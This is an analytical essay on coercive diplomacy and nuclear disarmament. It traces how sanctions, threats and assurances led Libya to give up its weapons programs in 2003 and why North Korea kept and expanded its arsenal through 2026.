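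Braut-Hegghammer's interviews support both views. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she writes that some officials told her there had not been much of a program and that Libya got a lot for it. But Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, who ran the program, said Libya had been five years from a bomb. She calls that estimate unrealistic but thinks senior officials may have believed it. In her half of Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (2013), she reports that IAEA inspectors thought Libya was three or four years from even starting up its enrichment plant. Libya would still have had to find people to run the plant.

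Gaddafi's decision depended on what he thought he was giving up, so Pauly's evidence is more useful for explaining it, even though Saif and Matuq both had reasons to exaggerate the program. The inspectors' view matters more for judging whether pressure can undo a finished capability. In 2003 Libya gave up a large order of equipment that it could not yet use.

### Two decades of pressure

The United States named Libya a state sponsor of terrorism in 1979. It stopped buying Libyan crude oil in 1982, and in January 1986 it imposed a comprehensive embargo and froze Libyan assets. Libya's oil revenue fell from $21 billion to $5.4 billion between 1981 and 1986, mainly because oil prices collapsed. *Libya* (Nephew, 2018) explains that American buyers switched to North Sea oil and other countries bought what Libya could no longer sell to the United States. Italy's share of Libyan oil exports rose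 from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987. The embargo did more harm in the oilfields that American companies had managed, which lost spare parts and expertise.

Military threats became credible in 1986. On April 5 Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, killing three people. Ten days later American aircraft struck targets in Libya, including one of Gaddafi's homes. According to Pauly, the raid showed the Libyans that the Soviet Union would not protect them, but they responded by moving the nuclear program further underground. Gaddafi said the Arabs needed the bomb to defend themselves. In December 1988 Libyan agents blew up Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. In 1989 a French airliner exploded over Niger in another attack linked to Libya.

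The Reagan administration wanted Gaddafi gone, so he had little to gain by changing his policies. Jentleson and Whytock add that the air strikes, which were meant to provoke a coup, strengthened him against his rivals instead.

The UN Security Council imposed its own sanctions in April 1992, after Gaddafi refused to hand over two intelligence officers accused of the Lockerbie bombing. It banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. In November 1993 it added a ban on many kinds of oil equipment and a partial freeze on government assets, but it never banned Libyan oil sales.

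These years were hard for ordinary Libyans. Nephew cites figures showing the economy grew by only 0.8 percent a year from 1992 to 1999, and prices tripled between 1992 and 1997 while salaries stayed fixed. Unemployment reached 30 percent. Libyan officials later said sanctions had cost the country more than $30 billion, though low oil prices and Gaddafi's mismanagement also did a lot of damage.

The UN embargo also seems to have disrupted the nuclear program, although the embargo was a response to Lockerbie. In 1991, Libya had agreed to buy centrifuge technology from Khan. It later told the IAEA that the embargo in particular had kept the deal from going through, and that much of the equipment had stayed in storage in Dubai. The agency found nothing to contradict this. But in 1995, with sanctions still in force, Libya decided to revive the program and went back to Khan.

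Pauly attributes the revival to Libyan doubts that concessions would bring relief. Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear program before the UN sanctions began, but the United States had shown no interest. Gaddafi therefore kept looking for an opening to Washington while building up the program in case he did not find one.

### Separating Lockerbie from the weapons

The diplomatic opening came as support for the UN sanctions weakened. By 1997 the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity wanted them lifted, and Russia and Nelson Mandela were calling for a compromise over the trial. Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, later wrote that her government began to consider other options as keeping the sanctions in place looked less likely. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to let a Scottish court try the two suspects in the Netherlands, with the Security Council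 suspending its sanctions when they arrived.

Gaddafi worried that the trial would be used to bring down his government, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Mandela had to assure him that it would not. The suspects arrived on April 5, 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. The United States kept its own, and US officials told the Libyans that these now depended on their weapons programs. Each demand therefore had its own punishment, which is Pauly's remedy for a coercer with several demands.

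Secret talks between the three governments began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says that at the first round Libya officially offered to end its weapons programs. The Americans did not take up the offer. Jentleson and Whytock attribute the delay partly to intelligence reports that there was no urgent danger and partly to the families of the Lockerbie victims, who wanted their own case settled first. In 2000 the Americans suspended the talks because they feared that news of them would leak during the presidential campaign.

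After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Gaddafi gave intelligence on terrorists to the United States. According to his foreign minister, President Bush sent word through the president of Algeria that if Libya did not get rid of its weapons, he would destroy them "and destroy everything". Gaddafi kept buying despite this threat from a president already at war in Afghanistan. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant.

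### The talks of 2003

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Saif al-Islam told the British intelligence service, MI6, that Libya wanted to discuss "clearing the air" about its weapons. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, persuaded Bush to negotiate. Bush gave the task to the CIA, partly to keep it from officials who might oppose a deal. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, in Geneva in mid-April.

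The talks achieved little over the next few months. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, and were told they had to give up the weapons first. In early September Gaddafi received Kappes and Allen in the office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He said he wanted to "clean the file", then angrily denied having any weapons of this kind.

In early October the CIA and MI6 had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, searched at the Italian port of Taranto on its way to Libya. They found centrifuge equipment from Khan's network in five containers labeled as used machine parts. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who did not know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the White House kept it quiet. On October 7 Kappes and Allen flew to Libya and showed Kusa what they had found.

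Less than two weeks later, Libya let in a team of American and British experts. They learned about missiles and chemical weapons, but the Libyans insisted that the nuclear work was only for power. On November 20, at a hotel in the English countryside, Kappes gave the Libyans a friendly letter from Bush and a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing centrifuges. During a second visit, from December 1 to 12, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons, revealed the uranium hexafluoride and handed over the warhead designs.

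Pauly stresses that Libya made each admission after being shown proof that the other side already knew most of it. He recommends presenting such proof when a state has to confess to a secret program.

American troops then captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq, and Gaddafi hesitated. His government suggested postponing the announcement and asked for assurances that he would not be next. Blair called him and promised that Britain and the United States would respond well if he was explicit about the weapons and getting rid of them. The negotiators had already met at a London club to work on the wording of the announcement. On December 19 the Libyan foreign minister read out the statement, and Gaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

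### Removing the equipment and lifting the sanctions

Libya invited inspectors in and soon joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reported that within a year Libya had opened ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites and allowed foreign officials to remove and destroy all the key parts of the program. The United States and Britain took the nuclear equipment themselves. A participant in the diplomacy recalls in *Al Majalla* that the IAEA was barred from the dismantling and that Libya was desperate to have sanctions lifted.

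The IAEA had to check Libya's account of its past nuclear work, which was easier than in South Africa because Libya had made no enriched uranium. But some records were missing, and Libya's first account had gaps. In 2007 members of Khan's network told the agency about dealings with Libya before 1995 that the Libyans had left out, and Libya then supplied the details. The agency concluded in 2008 that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings. It uses that phrase when it lacks the information to confirm a statement but has no credible evidence against it.

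The inspectors could put Libya's copies of the warhead documents under seal outside the country, but they could not secure other copies. They found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to spread.

Relief from sanctions came in stages.

| Date | Relief | What Libya had done |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | UN suspends its sanctions | Handed over the Lockerbie suspects |
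| September 2003 | UN ends its sanctions | Accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.7 billion |
| February 2004 | US lifts its travel ban | Joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and begun disarming |
| April 2004 | US starts easing its trade sanctions | Signed an agreement for wider IAEA inspections |
| September 2004 | US ends most remaining sanctions | Let the Khan network's supplies leave the country |
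| May–June 2006 | US restores full relations and takes Libya off its terrorism list | Given further assurances on terrorism |

The last step took longer because of reports that Libya had plotted to kill the Saudi crown prince. Even so, the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions within nine months of the announcement. The president could do this quickly because most of them depended on a national emergency that he had the power to end.

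### Why Gaddafi agreed

Libya had raised its weapons programs with the Americans in the 1990s and approached the British before the invasion of Iraq began. It had also revealed the most secret parts of its nuclear program before American troops captured Saddam, and his capture made Gaddafi hesitate. The Bush administration nevertheless credited the invasion for Libya's decision to give up the programs, and Vice President Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced it five days after the capture.

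Even so, Iraq may have mattered a good deal. Saif al-Islam approached MI6 before the invasion, but it was already widely expected, so fear could still have been a motive. Jentleson and Whytock think force was a factor but probably not the most important one. They quote an American official who believed it "accelerated" Libya's decision.

They put more weight on a combination of diplomacy and politics inside Libya. In their view, coercion works best when the demand is limited enough to achieve with the means available, each concession earns something in return, and the threatened consequences of refusal are believable. Its success also depends on whether influential people in the target state gain or lose from compliance, because those who gain pass the outside pressure on to the ruler and those who lose block it.

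Gaddafi had faced a coup attempt in 1993 and an Islamist insurgency later in the decade. In 1998 he sided with officials who wanted foreign investment against hard-liners who wanted to keep defying the West. American oil companies had built much of the country's energy industry, so European partners could not fully replace them. The head of Libya's national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had been searching junkyards for parts to recondition. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s.

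The timing weakens this explanation, because Libya's economy was already recovering when Gaddafi gave in. Oil had risen from $12 a barrel in 1998 to $28 in 2003, Libya's annual oil revenue had roughly doubled, and the UN sanctions had been suspended for more than four years. Economic need explains well why Libya kept seeking a deal, but not why it held back its nuclear secrets until the end of 2003.

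Pauly argues that the missing element was a believable promise that Libya would be safe if it complied. He rates how the Libyans saw the threats and assurances at seven points in time.

| Date | Nuclear concession | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Credibility of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | No | Low | Low | Not rated |
| 1986 | No | High | High | Low |
| 1995 | No | High | High | Low |
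| 1998 | No | High | Medium | Low |
| 2001 | No | Higher | High | Low |
| March 2003 | No | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| December 2003 | Yes | Higher | Higher | High |

The threats were already credible and severe in 1986, seventeen years before Libya gave up the program. Pauly does not count the early refusals as strong support for his theory, because until 1998 the United States wanted to remove Gaddafi and no promise could have made that demand acceptable. The last four rows are the useful ones to compare. The threat ratings are the same in March and December 2003, but the assurance rating rises from its lowest point to high.

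The United States and Britain worked hard to reassure Gaddafi in those months. Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the *BBC China* had convinced his father of their good faith, but he said so after the deal, when he had good reason to present it as an agreement among friends. The high rating for December is also generous, because the Libyans had asked for a security guarantee and, as Braut-Hegghammer reports for the Wilson Center, did not get one.

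The seizure of the ship also showed that the CIA had penetrated Khan's network, so Libya could no longer hope to finish the program in secret. Libya could not make the missing centrifuge parts itself, so the program was now worth less to it, which lowered V in the compliance rule. The seizure probably raised p by giving the United States a case for punishment, and keeping the seizure secret may have lowered q. According to a Libyan transcript that journalists found after Gaddafi's fall, Kappes made both points in November when he remarked that in other circumstances the evidence might have been used against Libya at the UN, then returned to the subject of better relations.

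Better records could help decide between these explanations. The most useful would show what Libya offered in 1999. If Gaddafi was ready to hand over his centrifuges then, he needed neither the example of Iraq nor much assurance. If he was offering only his chemical weapons, or just testing the Americans, the explanations based on Iraq and on assurance become stronger. New orders to Khan after March 2003 would suggest that Gaddafi was still trying to get a bomb while he negotiated. Deliveries alone would be weaker evidence, since Libya had paid for them earlier. Minutes of meetings in Tripoli in October 2003 might show whether his advisers treated the seizure mainly as a threat, a reassurance or the end of their supply line. Few American documents are public, and nobody knows how many of the Libyan ones survived the war.

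On present evidence, sanctions gave Libya a lasting reason to seek a deal, and the Lockerbie settlement made one possible. The exposure of the Khan network probably decided when Gaddafi confessed. Economic pressure played a bigger role than in South Africa, because the Libyans badly wanted the American sanctions lifted and knew that giving up the weapons would achieve this. Nephew, who is sympathetic to sanctions, says only that they may have been "a useful catalyst".

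### The intervention of 2011

Libya got much of what it had been promised. In January 2005 American companies won eleven of fifteen new oil exploration contracts, and foreign investment tripled between 2004 and 2005, then doubled the next year. Rising oil prices helped, but investment grew much faster than prices. Libya won a seat on the UN Security Council in 2007. Still, many of the officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 already felt cheated. They had expected a broader economic revival, and they resented the suggestion that Libya had given in out of fear. Corruption and unpredictable laws under Gaddafi were a large part of why that revival never came.

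In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi. On February 22 he promised on television to "cleanse Libya, house by house". Three days later the United States froze nearly $30 billion of Libyan state assets, according to The Sentry (2026). On March 17 the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American, British and French forces then began air strikes, which NATO soon took over. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. Global Policy Forum summarizes an argument from the *London Review of Books* that London, Paris and Washington used the resolution's wording as permission to change the regime.

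Pauly says that the United States and Britain broke their word. Britain's promise was more explicit, because in 2006 it had signed a letter with Libya in which each side promised not to use force against the other. The United States had put no such promise in writing. Pauly found that the 2003 bargain hardly came up when President Obama and his advisers debated intervention. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

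There is no good evidence that the 2003 deal was a trap. The United States restored relations and left Gaddafi in power for more than seven years, and it attacked because of an uprising that nobody had planned for in 2003. But this would do little to reassure a ruler considering a similar deal. Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's main worries in 2003 was that without the program, Western powers might one day back a popular revolt against him. The assurances Gaddafi received covered disputes over weapons and terrorism but did not protect him against Western support for a revolt.

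It is unclear whether keeping the program would have saved Gaddafi. Braut-Hegghammer wrote in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that states would have been much more reluctant to bomb Libya in 2011 if it had had nuclear weapons. That is surely right, but her research suggests that Libya probably would not have had any by then even if it had kept the program. An unfinished program might also have given other states another reason to attack.

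Gaddafi still had chemical weapons, and they did not deter NATO. The Washington Institute noted before his fall that Libya had dismantled its nuclear program quickly but put off destroying its chemical stockpile. Libya had also hidden part of that stockpile. In late 2011 the new Libyan authorities reported undeclared chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, and in January 2012 its inspectors confirmed that they included artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Gaddafi had therefore not fully kept his side of the bargain, but this cannot have been a reason for the intervention, because the undeclared weapons were discovered only afterward.

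Other governments drew their own conclusions from his fall, and North Korean officials cited it as a reason to keep their weapons.

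## North Korea keeps its arsenal, 1994–2026

North Korea has faced heavier sanctions than South Africa or Libya did, and it has kept its weapons. Over three decades of on-and-off negotiation, it went from one small reactor and a few kilograms of plutonium to an arsenal of perhaps 60 warheads. The governments negotiating with it first aimed to close a reactor site and later to remove finished bombs, but they did not increase the rewards they offered in proportion.

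### The freeze of 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. The inspectors' chemical analysis pointed to several rounds of separation, so North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

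In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and American intelligence agencies thought the country might already have enough for one or two. The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions and considered bombing the site. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, to accept a freeze.

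The Agreed Framework of October 1994 required North Korea to halt its plutonium program immediately and dismantle the facilities later. North Korea shut the reactor and its reprocessing plant, stopped building two larger reactors, and left the fuel rods in storage under IAEA monitoring. The United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, steps toward normal relations, and two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. North Korea did not have to account for the plutonium it had produced earlier until much of the light-water reactor project was complete.

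The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but both sides neglected other parts of the bargain. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing. Oil often arrived late, most American trade sanctions stayed until 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998 and bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, who was also supplying Libya. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

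In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about uranium enrichment. The Americans thought the officials had admitted to it, but North Korea denied that they had. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor, announced on January 10, 2003, that it was leaving the NPT, and extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods. John Bolton, then at the State Department, later described the intelligence on enrichment as "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". He acted much like one of Pauly's spoilers, but from inside the American government.

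### Six-party talks and six tests

In August 2003 China began hosting six-party talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. The Bush administration wanted complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement. In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons. That September it agreed in a joint statement to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programs and return to the NPT. The United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea, and the other parties offered energy aid and agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time".

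Days before the joint statement, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean funds, and banks elsewhere began turning away North Korean customers for fear of the same treatment. The Treasury was acting against counterfeiting and other crimes, so a nuclear concession would not have ended the penalty. North Korea stayed away from the talks and carried out its first nuclear test on October 9, 2006.

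The next deal, in February 2007, was more modest. North Korea shut Yongbyon and began disabling it in return for fuel oil and the release of the frozen money. It blew up the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008, handed over some 18,000 pages of operating records and declared just under 40 kilograms of plutonium. President Bush removed North Korea from the terrorism list that October. The talks then broke down over how to check the declaration, because North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples. Even in South Africa, which cooperated, such checks had taken years. After the Security Council condemned its rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea quit the talks, expelled the inspectors again and tested a second device in May.

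In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scholars a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. In an agreement announced on February 29, 2012, it promised to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States promised 240,000 tons of food aid. Six weeks later North Korea launched a long-range rocket carrying a satellite, and the United States canceled the food aid. North Korea then conducted four more nuclear tests, one in 2013, two in 2016 and one in September 2017. Its first test, in 2006, had yielded less than a kiloton. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* puts the yield of the 2017 test at 100 to 370 kilotons.

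| Date | What North Korea held | Demand | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Plutonium for one or two bombs, and rods with enough for five or six more | Freeze plutonium production, dismantle the plants later | Two reactors, fuel oil, steps toward normal relations |
| 2005 | Declared weapons, none tested | Give up all weapons and programs, rejoin the NPT | Energy aid, a statement of no intent to attack |
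| 2007 | One tested device, plutonium for several more | Shut and disable Yongbyon, declare all programs | Fuel oil or equivalent aid worth a million tons, removal from the terrorism list |
| 2012 | Two tests, an enrichment plant | Suspend tests, launches and enrichment at Yongbyon | Food aid |
| 2019 | Six tests, perhaps 20 to 30 warheads, intercontinental missiles | Give up all weapons, material and plants | Sanctions relief and investment, mostly after disarmament |

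By 2005 the agreed end point included giving up weapons that had probably not existed in 1994, and the value of the program to the government (V in the compliance rule) had risen accordingly. The demands in the table do not rise steadily, however, because the deals of 2007 and 2012 covered only first steps.

### Sanctions on the whole economy

The first UN sanctions, from 2006 on, mainly targeted weapons, luxury goods, and the people and firms behind the arms programs. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, the Security Council began targeting the sectors that earned the country foreign currency.

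| Resolution | Main economic measures |
|---|---|
| 2270, March 2016 | Ban on gold, titanium and rare-earth exports; ban on coal and iron exports, with an exemption for ordinary people's livelihoods |
| 2321, November 2016 | Cap on coal exports of about $400 million a year; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2371, August 2017 | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports; no increase in workers abroad |
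| 2375, September 2017 | Ban on textile exports and joint ventures; first cap on refined oil imports |
| 2397, December 2017 | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year, crude capped at 4 million; ban on food and machinery exports and on imports of industrial machinery, vehicles and metals; workers abroad to return within two years |

KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, compiles the usual estimates of North Korean trade from its partners' figures.

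| Year | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2017 | $1.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2019 | $0.28 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2020 | $0.09 billion | $0.8 billion |

North Korea's recorded exports fell by about 91 percent between 2016 and 2018. Few sanctions campaigns have cut a country's legal sales so fast. The South Korean central bank estimated that North Korea's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. But imports fell by only about 30 percent over the same two years, and the price of rice and the exchange rate in North Korean markets stayed fairly steady. In 2018 the country bought about $2.4 billion more than it officially sold. Reserves, the wages of workers abroad, smuggling and theft presumably paid for the difference, but nobody outside the government knows how much came from each.

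### Why the sanctions did not compel

China accounted for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade after 2016 and supplied its crude oil by pipeline. It voted for all five resolutions, and it must have enforced the export bans in 2017 and 2018, because North Korea's exports could hardly have collapsed otherwise. But it would not let the Security Council cut off the crude oil. China dislikes North Korea's bombs, but it has more to fear from a collapse that sends refugees over the border and brings American troops closer to it. The Soviet Union had not protected Libya, and South Africa had no great power that would keep it supplied whatever it did. North Korea could count on China to stop the pressure before it threatened the regime's survival.

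North Korea also evaded the bans. Its tankers took on oil from other ships at sea, and coal carriers switched off their tracking signals. A UN panel of experts monitoring the sanctions reported an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, worth about $370 million. This was more than the value of all its recorded exports for the year, so the official figures overstate what the sanctions achieved.

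North Korea now also raises money by stealing cryptocurrency. In its last annual report, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor for taking more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in late October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *FBI says North Korea behind $6 billion crypto theft from Binance* adds that investigators link the same group to a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Kim Yo-jong, sister of current leader Kim Jong-un, rejects the Binance finding.

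If the FBI is right, a single theft was worth more than twice what North Korea earned from all its exports in 2016, the year before the toughest bans. The government will end up with less than $6 billion, because the thieves still have to launder the money and exchanges can block some of it. The government also has to find someone willing to sell it banned goods. But bans on coal and textiles cannot stop this kind of income.

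The regime has also been able to shift the hardship onto its population. Several hundred thousand people died in the famine of the 1990s, and by some estimates many more, while weapons work continued. When Kim closed the border against Covid-19 in 2020, imports fell to less than a third of their 2018 level. This was a deeper cut than the Security Council had imposed, and the regime survived it. In Libya, some officials around Gaddafi wanted foreign investment and stood to gain from a deal. If North Korea has such a faction, it has had no visible influence on the weapons program.

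Russia became a second protector after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That May, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile tests. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions, with China abstaining, and the panel shut down a month later. Eleven governments set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate. Russia also shipped North Korea more refined oil than the UN cap allowed, and the two countries signed a mutual defense treaty in June 2024. North Korea sent Russia millions of artillery shells and, in late 2024, more than 10,000 soldiers.

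The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) quotes the commander of US forces in Korea as saying that Russia was "expanding sharing of space, nuclear, and missile-applicable technology". Russian help explains much of why sanctions are weaker now and why North Korea has so little interest in talks. It cannot explain North Korea's refusals up to 2019, because Russia was still voting for sanctions then, or at least leaving them in place.

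### The Hanoi summit

Kim stopped nuclear testing in April 2018, and in June he met President Trump in Singapore, where he promised to "work toward" the complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula. Their joint statement contained no schedule or definition of denuclearization. In September Kim told the South Korean president that he would permanently dismantle the facilities at Yongbyon if the United States took "corresponding measures".

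Trump and Kim discussed exchanging sanctions relief for nuclear dismantlement in Hanoi on February 27 and 28, 2019, but left without an agreement. Trump said afterward that the North Koreans had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety". Foreign Minister Ri Yong-ho contradicted him at a press conference in the middle of the night. Ri said North Korea had asked for relief only from the civilian parts of five of eleven UN resolutions. In return, he said, it had offered to dismantle all of Yongbyon's plutonium and uranium plants, with American experts present, and to promise in writing to stop testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. According to Ri, the Americans had insisted on one more step beyond dismantling Yongbyon.

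The two accounts are closer than they sound. North Korea asked for relief from only some of the resolutions, but the five it named, from 2016 and 2017, contained nearly all the economic pressure. An American official conceded that North Korea had not asked for an end to the restrictions on weapons, but said the relief it did seek was worth billions of dollars.

The sides also disagreed over what North Korea was offering. American officials said the North Koreans had been vague about which parts of Yongbyon the offer covered. Trump said the Americans had raised another site, which the North Koreans were surprised they knew about. Outside analysts took it to be an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. If Kim had got what he asked for, he would have kept his warheads, his missiles and at least one enrichment plant, and the United States would have lost most of the pressure it needed to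 bargain over them.

The United States asked for far more than Kim had offered. Reuters reported a month later that Trump had handed Kim a paper calling on North Korea to transfer its weapons and bomb fuel to the United States and dismantle its chemical and biological programs. Bolton, by then national security adviser, recalls in *The Room Where It Happened* (2020) that Trump also suggested smaller deals, such as cutting sanctions by a percentage or adding long-range missiles to Kim's offer, but that Kim would not go beyond Yongbyon.

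A deal was difficult partly because neither side could easily take back its concession. Restoring the sanctions would have required a Security Council vote, which China or Russia could have vetoed. North Korea could not have quickly rebuilt a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Choe Son-hui, then a vice foreign minister, said that Trump had been open to easing sanctions on condition that they return if nuclear work resumed, until Bolton and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo objected. Her account blamed Trump's advisers for the failure, which suited North Korea because it left room for more talks with Trump. But a clause of that kind would have addressed the difficulty of restoring sanctions.

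American law further weakened the promise of relief. Under a 2016 act of Congress, even a temporary suspension of many US sanctions required progress on matters such as counterfeiting, prison camps and foreigners whom North Korea had abducted. Kim could have surrendered every warhead and still not met those conditions. South Africa had faced the same problem with the sanctions imposed over apartheid.

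### The "Libya model"

Bolton had made it harder to reassure North Korea before the first summit. In television interviews on April 29, 2018, he said the administration had in mind "the Libya model from 2003, 2004". He meant that equipment would be quickly removed to the United States and rewards would follow. On May 16 Kim Kye-gwan, a veteran North Korean negotiator, replied that his country was not Libya or Iraq, whose governments had met a miserable end. He also called it absurd to compare North Korea, which had nuclear weapons, with Libya, which had only begun to develop them.

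Trump tried to calm the dispute the next day but made it worse. He said he was not using the Libyan model, but he seemed to be thinking of the 2011 war, which he called "total decimation". He added that the same would probably happen to North Korea without a deal, and Vice President Pence repeated the warning. Choe called Pence a "political dummy", and Trump canceled the summit on May 24 and revived it about a week later. Bolton used "Libyan model" to mean a disarmament procedure, while Trump used it as a threat. North Korea took it to mean that disarmament would lead to the destruction Trump had threatened.

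North Korean officials had been making that argument for years. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the foreign ministry said the war had shown that only a strong deterrent could prevent an attack. In March 2011, days after air strikes on the country began, a ministry spokesman said the West had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. State media made the argument again after the nuclear test of January 2016, citing Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi.

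Libya cannot have been North Korea's original reason for keeping its nuclear weapons. North Korea had tested two devices before Gaddafi fell in 2011, and it had already scorned suggestions that it follow Libya's example in January 2004, when Libya's bargain still looked like a success. It also remained willing to negotiate after 2011, agreeing to the food deal in 2012 and offering to give up Yongbyon in 2018. North Korean officials also had an obvious reason to cite Libya, since doing so let them present their refusal to disarm as prudence.

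Still, the fear behind the argument was probably real. The United States had fought North Korea in the 1950s, considered bombing it in 1994 and removed Saddam. In March 2013 Kim told a party meeting that countries which gave up their deterrents under American pressure had ended as victims, and the party adopted a policy of building nuclear weapons and the economy together. The timing fits the view that Libya hardened the policy, although Kim had recently inherited power and had his own reasons to claim the bomb as an achievement. Libya most likely confirmed a belief the leadership already held, and the later strikes on Iran can only have strengthened it. In terms of the compliance rule, Kim had reason to think that giving up the weapons would raise q, the chance of punishment after compliance, whatever any American president promised.

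### A status written into law

North Korea has gradually written its nuclear status into law. It described itself as a nuclear-armed state in its constitution in 2012, passed a law on the purpose of the weapons in 2013 and set out the conditions for using them in another law in September 2022. When the 2022 law passed, Kim said that there could be no more bargaining over the weapons and that his enemies could keep up their sanctions for a hundred years. These laws make a reversal more humiliating and let his diplomats refuse to discuss denuclearization, although Kim could still rewrite them.

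North Korean diplomats repeatedly called the country's nuclear status irreversible in 2026. In June, after the United States and its allies restated their goal of denuclearization, the foreign ministry called it an "irreversibly finalized matter", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter* (2026). Space War's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026) notes that when President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang around that time, neither side's official media mentioned denuclearization. In September, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son-gyong told the UN General Assembly that nothing could reverse the country's nuclear status "in any circumstances or by any means", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026).

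On November 4, Kim Yo-jong said that dialogue with the United States was one option for peace, but that she saw no reason for it unless Washington dropped its "hostile policy" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must*, 2026). Her examples of that policy included the Binance accusation, military drills and the allies' commitment to denuclearization. Her condition would therefore require the United States to stop demanding denuclearization before talks could start.

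Later that month Trump offered to meet Kim while he was in China for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Kim did not publicly answer. Days later, on November 25, he toured two plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to CP24's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). He called the arsenal and its growth "an irreversible reality". Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026) reports that he justified the build-up by citing the "reckless nuclear arms build-up" of hostile states nearby. Trump denied that Kim had ignored him and said they would meet at a better time.

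Kim has the means to do what he says. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports Kim's claim in June that North Korea's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. The claim may be inflated, but the head of the IAEA said the plant shown in photographs that month matched a new building the agency had been watching at Yongbyon. Kim also appeared to set a new, undisclosed target for the number of warheads.

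Estimates of the arsenal vary widely because North Korea publishes no figures. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) explains that analysts rely mainly on what they can observe of a state's forces and on the material it is thought to have produced. Davenport cites a March 2026 Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 60 warheads. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who think North Korea has assembled about 50 and has material for up to 90. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports the highest estimate, from a think tank, which is more than double the usual figure.

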